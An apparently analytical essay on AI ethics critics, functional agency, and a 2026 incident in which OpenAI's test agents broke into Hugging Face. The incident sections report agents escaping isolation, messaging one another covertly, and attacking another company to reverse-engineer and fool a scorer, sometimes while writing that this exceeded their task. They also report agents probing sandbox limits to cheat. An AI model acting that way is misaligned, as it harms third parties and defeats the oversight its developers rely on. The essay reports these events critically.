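The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen. He called this the intentional stance. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stress that the stance is only a strategy for prediction, and that using it doesn't commit anyone to believing the program really wants anything. The program scores the positions each move could lead to and picks the best move. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. It can do this without knowing what a queen is, so pursuing an objective does not require understanding. The program also harms nobody, because it can act only on the board.

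In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It slowed or disabled thousands of computers, largely because it copied itself far more often than he had expected. Morris had not meant to do that damage. The worm is a better example of a program causing harm without understanding anything than of one pursuing an objective, because it only repeated a few fixed techniques.

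An agent built on a large language model combines the chess program's ability to find another route with the worm's access to other people's computers. A developer gives the model a goal and connects it to software that can run commands or search the web. The results go back to the model, which produces the next step. This loop doesn't require the model to connect words with the world in Bender and Koller's sense.

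Step 2 is therefore false as a general rule. Someone could replace it with the weaker premise that a system without understanding will make too many mistakes to pursue an objective for long in unfamiliar surroundings. That prediction is reasonable, but it is about ability, so tests can refute it. Also, an agent that makes many mistakes is not necessarily safe.

Another objection is that the goals aren't the agent's own. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, report critics' view that systems based on language models have no goals independent of their prompts, and they call the agency of such systems a "facade". The chess program didn't choose to play chess either. But the danger often lies in the means an agent uses, which the person who set the goal may not have asked for or foreseen.

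### Functional agency

Functional agency is the ability to select actions that reliably advance an objective, with or without understanding or intention. Observers can test for it by blocking a system's usual route to its objective and seeing whether it finds another. A chess program passes this test easily, but Morris's worm could do little beyond its preprogrammed methods.

Freire and colleagues use the similar term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and decide where to use it. They want to acknowledge what such systems can do without implying that the systems have human-like intentions or bear moral responsibility. Definitions like these are broad, and Gardner and Baulin point out that some formal definitions of an agent include thermostats and possibly soap bubbles. Functional agency alone is therefore weak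 evidence of danger. A system's danger depends on how many different things it can do, how well it gets round obstacles and what it can access.

Researchers have begun to look for the internal causes of such behaviour. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define a belief by its function, as an internal representation that guides what a model does next. They gave two models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, questions with misleading hints. In one example, the prompt attributes to the BBC the claim that New York is the capital of France, and then asks for the capital. They measured how strongly each candidate answer dominated the model's internal activity while it reasoned:

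BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b)

Here g is the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, |g| is its length in tokens, and L is the number of layers in the model. The term h_i^ℓ is the internal activity at token i and layer ℓ. The function ψ equals 1 if the researchers could decode the belief b from that activity, and 0 otherwise. Belief dominance, or BD, is the share of token and layer pairs where they could decode the belief.

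The more dominant belief predicted the final answer. When the researchers amplified one belief, they could steer the answer with a success rate of 66.7 to 85.4 percent. This suggests that something that functions partly like a belief helps cause what these models do. However, the only "actions" in the study were answers to questions, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues do not claim to have tested whether the models are conscious.

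Critics often object that all such talk is anthropomorphism, which means describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. People do this too readily. Freire and colleagues cite a classic animation by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles, and they find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. This is a good reason not to infer from a chatbot's friendly tone that it cares about anyone. But a record of break-ins is still evidence that an agent can break in, because the record would be the same whatever anyone believed about the agent's mind.

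### How words can move the blame

The critics also make a stronger claim, which does not depend on denying functional agency. They argue that words such as "rogue" move blame from the company to the machine. Gebru and her co-authors made a similar point in 2023 about the pause letter's "powerful digital minds". Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. A sentence such as "the model went rogue" presents the model as the one responsible.
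2. Readers who have been handed a culprit are less likely to ask who designed the test, chose its safeguards and missed the warnings.
3. No court can fine a machine or send it to prison, so blaming the machine has no consequences.
4. Such language therefore protects the company, whatever the machine can or cannot do.

All of this could be true even if functional agency is real. A dog has intentions, yet in many places its owner must pay when it bites someone. An American court convicted Morris after his 1988 worm spread out of control. Functional agency can even increase a company's responsibility, because the company has more to guard against when its system is known to look for ways around obstacles than when its software repeats fixed steps.

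The claim about readers needs evidence, and reactions to the break-in at Hugging Face provide only mixed support. News reports described the models as "rogue". But Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Greg Casar, a member of Congress, responded by calling for mandatory independent testing. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, demanded far more detail from the company. This language evidently did not stop people from holding OpenAI to account, although they might have pressed it harder if the headlines had named the company as the intruder.

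### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a known software flaw and has to use it to retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

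OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another in shared software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

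The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without completing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that a scorer would check how they had got each answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had for full marks. They badly misunderstood their situation and still broke into another company, which is strong evidence against the idea that an agent's mistakes make it safe.

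Newton's reader might reply that the agents were only carrying out their prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the test asked them to use the intended method, so in that sense they were not doing what they had been told. They were trying to get a high score, as their training had encouraged. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while some refused. These passages show that the models could correctly describe the limits without keeping to them, but not that anything inside the models felt torn. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

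OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Agents had started leaving messages for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal team noticed some of the messages, as well as forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its tests, but the people who led the repair did not know how significant the messages were. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

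OpenAI also ran the test without its product safeguards or its system for monitoring what models write as they reason. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first alert that led OpenAI to investigate the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the enormous records. Its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards, so the evidence about the safeguards comes from OpenAI itself.

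It is also unclear how typical the incident is of AI products. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and roughly 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected in July that OpenAI had not trained some of the models to behave well at all. If so, the incident would be weak evidence about whether such training works, and he warned people worried about AI against claiming too much.

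### What Gebru, Khlaaf and Newton concluded

Gebru reacted within days, before OpenAI and METR had published their reports. In the title of its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that it and Hugging Face "partner to address" the incident. In a LinkedIn post that Combs quotes, Gebru called this "a masterclass in branding and marketing". As she saw it, Hugging Face had caught OpenAI using bots to break in. She would have expected somebody to go to prison, but the discussion had moved to "model capabilities" and "rogue" models.

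Her complaint about the title is fair. "Partner" is an odd word for an intruder's relationship to its victim, even if the two later worked together. The comparison with a crime is harder to defend, because laws against hacking usually require that a person meant to gain access. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended the damage. OpenAI says that no human directed its agents' actions. If that is right, carelessness is a more plausible charge than hacking, and if the law punishes only people who intended a break-in, there might be nobody to punish. That possibility is a reason to take Gebru's worry about responsibility seriously.

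Some people outside the critics' circle shared her objection to the company's tone. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, compared the incident to a chemical company announcing that a potent product had eaten through its container. He said people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails rather than marvel at the chemical.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company's engineering for the incident. In an interview published by the institute, she says OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it completely. She calls talk of the models' autonomy "a convenient framing" because it excuses the company and makes its products sound unstoppable.

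OpenAI's later account supports much of Khlaaf's charge of neglect. Basic precautions may not have been enough, because the agents used previously unknown software flaws, though cutting the test off from the internet entirely might still have stopped them. Khlaaf also says that the models have no autonomy or intent. The reports don't establish that the agents intended anything, but they are strong evidence of functional agency, since the agents repeatedly found new routes to the same objective when OpenAI closed old ones. Accepting this would help her case. Ordinary care is enough to contain a program that repeats fixed steps, but one that searches for gaps needs much stricter precautions, so leaving it unmonitored is more negligent.

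Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues in Platformer both that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that the most advanced models are not fully under their makers' control. He agrees with the critics that attributing values and intent to models can excuse the people who built them from responsibility. But he thinks OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because the company had trained them to achieve objectives and then left them unattended for days. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, calling the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers want) as much as of security.

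Newton's view fits the evidence best, but "not fully under control" could mean that OpenAI couldn't control its agents or that it didn't try hard enough. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. If that figure is right, OpenAI already had much of the control it needed. But even a hundredfold reduction may leave some attempts when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

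### What to expect from later incidents

If Khlaaf is right, break-outs should happen mainly at companies that neglect basic precautions, and should nearly stop once those companies take them, even as models improve. If models are also becoming harder to control, as Newton thinks, break-outs should continue even at careful companies, and newer models should get past precautions that contained older ones. On Gebru's view, companies would keep presenting break-outs as evidence of what their models can do, and nobody would face legal consequences.

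Similar incidents were already on record. In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports make it hard to blame one careless firm. Khlaaf could still reply that the whole industry neglects the same precautions. Agents breaking out of a continuously monitored test with no internet connection would be stronger evidence against her view.

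There is already some evidence that an agent's training, as well as its surroundings, affects how readily it looks for a way out of its environment. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment to cheat during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The training reinforced this behaviour, which the company thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the July test. These are OpenAI's own findings, but if they are right, a company can also prevent harm through the way it trains a model, and is answerable if it fails to do so.

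Gebru's prediction about language has held up only partly. In its August account, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world and describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative", but it also lists its own mistakes in some detail. Writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators also called the incident "a major warning shot", which shows that people outside the company can use such language without trying to protect it.

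### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some AI ethics critics took the danger from agents seriously well before July 2026. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, was working at Hugging Face when she and three colleagues there argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arrange systems by how much control people hand over:

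| Type of system | What the model determines | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which basic path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
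| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, research, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how each step up this scale affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. For some values, such as efficiency, the benefits can grow along with the risks. They find that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. An agent that can write and run any code can create processes that its developers never foresaw and that the guardrails therefore don't cover. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify these risks, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

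Mitchell and colleagues support their conclusion with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews hurried to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The computers had no goals, so the case is good evidence that people should check what machines report, but it doesn't show that risk rises steadily with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues carefully analyze foreseeable harms but don't measure how often each type of system fails. Developers could also object that an agent saves much less time if a person has to approve its steps.

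Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have "genuine agency", because these systems are not known to have beliefs, desires or reasons for acting. They still fear that such agents could override human control, and compare the problem to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment popular among AI safety researchers in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything else to make them. They therefore accept step 1 of the argument that language models pose no danger as agents, but reject its conclusion.

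The Hugging Face incident also raises a difficulty for Mitchell and colleagues' proposed ban on building fully autonomous agents. They define such an agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". OpenAI had set constraints, but its agents got round them. The ban would therefore have to cover agents whose constraints might fail, so someone must be able to check whether those constraints will hold. Mitchell and colleagues say researchers still need to develop new methods for doing this.

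## The claim that extinction warnings distract and advertise

AI ethics critics also object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings themselves cause harm. This objection depends little on what AI agents can do. The critics claim that the warnings might make the public worry less about present harms, take money and researchers away from work on those harms, and lead lawmakers to pass weak rules or rules for machines that do not exist. They also claim that the warnings might help to sell AI by making it seem powerful.

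Richards and colleagues argue that money and attention are finite, and that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. But they admit that talk of rogue superintelligence also draws attention to AI safety in general. Someone frightened by a headline about extinction might read more about AI and become more worried about deepfakes. Both effects are plausible, and it would take evidence to show which is larger.

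### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Half of the 3,000 participants in Study 2 were British, and all the other participants were American.

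One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

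| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

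The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people think it more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. The result that best fits the critics' claim comes from Study 2, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower after reading about extinction. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and found a slight rise instead, but it had no British participants, so it was not an exact repetition. Across the groups in Study 3, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

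These results can't show what happens to people who read such headlines for years. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, but they recruited everyone through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and its users may not resemble the wider public. People can also give every harm a higher rating at once, while a front page or a minister's diary has limited space. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank harms or sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

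*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a response from the safety side, says the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Freire and colleagues accept that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim, in which individuals lose interest in present harms. They add that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation, where most critics expect the damage.

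Until recently, extinction warnings may have had too little effect on the public to distract from other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings had not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people.

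Ten months later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 25 million views within days, according to Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). The following week, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney wrote in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026) that friends, neighbours and relatives were turning to them for reassurance. Experiments from 2024 may be poor evidence about a public this alarmed.

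### Money and researchers

Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources as well as legislators' attention. That year's grants do not show resources being diverted. In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics, gave Gebru's institute DAIR $1 million for three years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave DAIR $1.1 million for two years. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying how quickly they would spend it.

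Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The grants might also have grown faster without the warnings, and figures from 2023 cannot show a slower change after that year.

The critics did not lose public attention that year either. Google searches for Gebru, Whittaker and the AI Now Institute were about as common or more common after the extinction coverage in spring 2023 as before it, and Whittaker and Bender gained followers on X faster during or soon after the coverage. This is weak evidence, since the release of ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general. Some of the attention may also have come from journalists who wanted a reply to the extinction statement, and those interviews did not necessarily cover other harms, such as wage theft.

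Environmental policy offers a rough parallel. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but in richer countries its share of deaths has fallen over the past three decades, even as concern about climate change grew. It might have fallen faster if climate change hadn't drawn attention away from it, so the comparison shows only that society can make progress on a present danger while worrying about a more distant one.

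Science and Culture Today quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI, who guesses that "doomers" have raised "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars". Even if he is right, the size of the total does not show that research on bias lost money. That would be true only if donors who now fund research on loss of control would have been willing to fund research on bias instead. Some might have been, but others came to AI because they worry about extinction and might otherwise have given to work on pandemics.

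Researchers' careers are harder to trace than grants, because a computer science student who decides to study loss of control instead of discrimination leaves no record of the topic they passed over. Distraction may be most likely in these career choices, since the two fields recruit from many of the same university departments, but the evidence for it is also thinnest here.

### Lawmakers

Concern about extinction reached governments. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", notes that the subject had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Governments' responses varied a good deal.

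President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the main American policy to follow the warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's summit a few days later fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to current harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes work, but the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals are reasons to doubt that they do.

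According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

More recently, critics have worried about Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator who shares their distrust of large companies. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, objected to a newspaper article in which Sanders warned that AI endangered civilisation. When Sanders held a panel on AI's "existential threat", Hanna said on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that it was disappointing to see him go "deeper and deeper into the doomer space". But the passage Muldowney quotes also covers the economy, politics, the environment, emotional wellbeing and how people raise their children, so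 Sanders seems to have added extinction to his concerns without dropping the others.

LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* gives a different reason to criticise him. It argues that politicians who accept that an AI revolution is near overlook the danger that investors have paid far too much for AI companies, and that a crash would damage the whole economy. This may be true, but politicians can overlook that danger without warning about extinction. A senator who spoke only about mass unemployment would make the same assumption about how powerful AI will be.

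It is also hard to blame the warnings for weak rules. AI companies still largely decide whether outside evaluators get access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, while state laws, agreements with the White House and bills in Congress are slowly creating requirements for independent audits. Critics can point out that three years of alarm have produced few binding rules, but companies lobby against strict rules whatever the reason for them, and alarm can also give politicians a reason to act. In September 2026, amid heavy newspaper coverage of Coxon's resignation, Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from Sam Altman about OpenAI's recent security failures, including the Hugging Face incident.

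People who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about what counts as a distraction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. The time at the British summit was well spent if he is right, and wasted if the chance is negligible.

### What the advertising claim predicts

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when people in the industry say their products could end the human race, they are saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx makes a similar case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and does not trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading. Bender and Hanna wrote in *The AI Con* that people who fear AI and people who celebrate it are "two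 sides of the same coin", because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

These critics do not all accuse the industry of lying. Bender and colleagues describe a subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. Duran introduces his November interview with Gebru by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme, but then says that she discusses the "cult-like behavior" of technology executives, which suggests sincerity, since cult members usually believe what they preach. The advertising claim is therefore more plausible as a claim about the warnings' effect than about what executives privately think. If the warnings affect sales or investment, this should show up in how companies sell their products and who buys them.

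If the warnings sell AI, revenue and investment should hold up or grow as people hear more of them, and they did. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). In November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. It sold shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports. OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

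A simpler explanation fits the same figures. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, attributes the growth in spending to Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Nearly 12,000 customers who each spend more than $100,000 a year brought in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Most pay according to how much they use, and many can cut back when a rival's model improves. A software company can see whether the code works, so fear of extinction is unlikely to keep it paying for a poor product. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed to about 50 percent in the third quarter, after revenue more than doubled in each of the previous two quarters.

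The critics' claim that extinction warnings work as advertising is more plausible for investors than for customers, because investors care about what a company could earn in the future. If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, its owners might also become extremely rich. But investors also reacted to ordinary financial news. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its accounts, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Nobody has separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of the sales figures.

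Anthropic's share prospectus lists catastrophic and existential risk among the dangers to investors. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that the company also warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its public positions on safety. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, since investors may sue over one that they hid. The mention of existential risk therefore need not be meant as advertising, though readers can still take it as a sign of the product's power. The passage about backlash suggests that Anthropic expects its warnings to do it some harm.

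### Pauses, a shelved release and a resignation

Advertising should also cost little compared with what it brings in, so actions that cost a company money are a better test of whether its warnings are advertising than its words are. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

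Holding back a model can be expensive. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Grandhi. If OpenAI's customers are similar, the company lost sales to rivals by holding back its newest model for nearly two months. The reason it gave was also unflattering, because an assistant that goes beyond its instructions and describes its own work badly is a defective product. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported the matter as a security problem rather than a triumph.

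OpenAI's delay is evidence against pure showmanship, but it could reflect ordinary quality control rather than fear of extinction. A company might delay a faulty product to avoid lawsuits, satisfy regulators or keep its customers. The pause was also short, and disconnecting the models from the internet is the sort of basic precaution that Heidy Khlaaf had accused OpenAI of neglecting.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI promoted its financial models, scientific work and lower cost, and said that its slides and spreadsheets "read less like AI". Bloomberg mentions no claim by the company that the model was dangerous. This counts against the simplest form of the advertising claim, because companies most want to sell a product when they launch it. Critics could answer that the warnings influence investors and politicians over years, while launch material is aimed at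 office managers.

Coxon's resignation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction warnings are advertising. He gave up a job at a company that was about to go public, and accused it of recklessness. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave similar warnings in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and so asks why a junior researcher caused such a panic. The book also shows that the argument did not begin as publicity for chatbots, which hardly anyone was selling in 2014, though companies can still profit from it.

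Some of the companies' other behavior is easier to explain if their fear is shallow. A firm that thought its product might kill everyone could be expected to stop making it, but Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times. Its defenders say that rivals would carry on without it, so a cautious company does more good by staying at the front of the field. That reasoning may be sincere, but it also justifies what an ordinary profit-seeking company would do anyway.

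The critics' best recent evidence concerns secrecy. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. A frightening claim about a product's power that outsiders lack the data to check is what Bender means by an unsubstantiated claim of power. But competition explains the secrecy well enough too, and a publicist would probably have avoided a week when American news was full of the midterm elections.

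### Profitable warnings and true ones

An extinction warning can raise an AI company's share price and still be true. When a roofer who would profit from the repair reports a leak, a sensible homeowner checks the ceiling instead of simply trusting or dismissing him. Similarly, an executive's interest in a warning is a reason to give less weight to his word, but not to the records of what a system did.

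Some of the most alarmed people don't sell AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that self-improving AI systems could soon be able to overpower humanity, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, fears an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Their organisations may benefit from public alarm, as Marcus suggests, and Mother Jones notes that their circle is small. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. These are reasons to want independent evidence, and Cotra herself has asked for "a far greater quantity and quality" of it.

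Executives can also profit from playing down the danger. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. That November Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions might crowd out more immediate problems. Both made much the same argument as the critics, and both worked for companies that would have had to obey any strict rules on advanced models. If a claim were false whenever executives could profit from it, the distraction claim would be false too.

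Prospect reports a better objection, about expertise. Bender complains that journalists believe whatever people in the industry say, whether they praise AI or fear it, and label everyone else "sceptics". Someone who trains models may know better than any outsider how often they ignore instructions, but that does not make him an authority on how governments would respond to an escaped system, or on whether it could survive without people to run its power stations. An estimate such as Hubinger's combines both kinds of judgement in one number, and his job gives him special knowledge of only some of what goes into it.

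## How the critics' predictions about language models have fared

AI ethics critics have written about language models for long enough to have a track record, which is a better guide to their expertise than their job titles. That record should be scored carefully because they seldom set out to forecast anything. Some of their statements express values, such as the view of Bender and colleagues in 2021 that researchers should consider environmental impact before anything else. Others are definitions, which is how Bender now describes "stochastic parrot". Others are warnings about what could happen if people carry on as they are. Only claims about what will or won't happen are predictions.

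Most of the warnings worth checking come from *Stochastic Parrots*. The sharpest claims about the limits of language models are older, and come from the tests of GPT-2 in the appendix to Bender and Koller's 2020 paper. Bender made another such claim later, in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, where she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". The lecture was probably in 2024, because The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* dates it to 12 November without a year, and Bender's own list of press coverage, *Media*, dates the article to 15 November 2024.

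The claims about money are more recent. In September 2025, an interview with Bender appeared under a Portuguese headline quoting the view that the bursting of the AI bubble would not be at all good. That December, WIRED published a forecast for 2026 by Hanna and Bender in Japanese, with a title that roughly means "Productivity gains from AI will end in illusion". The economist Servaas Storm, who is not an AI ethics critic but draws on Bender and Hanna's work, went further, writing in a 2025 paper that the bubble was "about to burst".

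The table pairs each statement with a finding that would count against it. A warning counts as right if the harm has clearly happened, even though nobody said it was certain to. The critics rarely said what would prove them wrong, so the tests were written afterwards, and someone else could reasonably choose stricter or looser ones.

| Statement | What would count against it | Result by November 2026 |
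|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no "pure LM" can complete "three plus five equals" | A model trained only on text does sums reliably | Wrong within weeks |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: a system that has learned only from text cannot help someone fight off a bear | Such a system gives useful advice | Wrong about today's chatbots, which learn from more than text prediction |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021: models will "reproduce and even amplify" bias | Tests find little bias in new models | Right about reproducing it, unclear about amplifying it |
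| Bender and colleagues, 2021: developers will build datasets that nobody has documented | Developers publish what their models learned from | Right, though secrecy may explain it better than size |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021: larger models will cost more energy | Electricity use stays flat as models grow | Right about the direction, but one supporting figure was far too high |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021: people will use fluent text to mislead | Such uses stay rare | Right, with little evidence on extremist recruitment |
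| Bender and colleagues, 2021: the pursuit of scale will draw effort away from other research | Other approaches keep their share of researchers | Right about the shift, unsettled on what it cost |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021: even large companies probably can't retrain models often enough to keep up with changing language | Companies update models several times a year | Mostly wrong |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021: scaling may be a dead end for language understanding | Larger models keep gaining new abilities | Wrong about abilities, no verdict on understanding |
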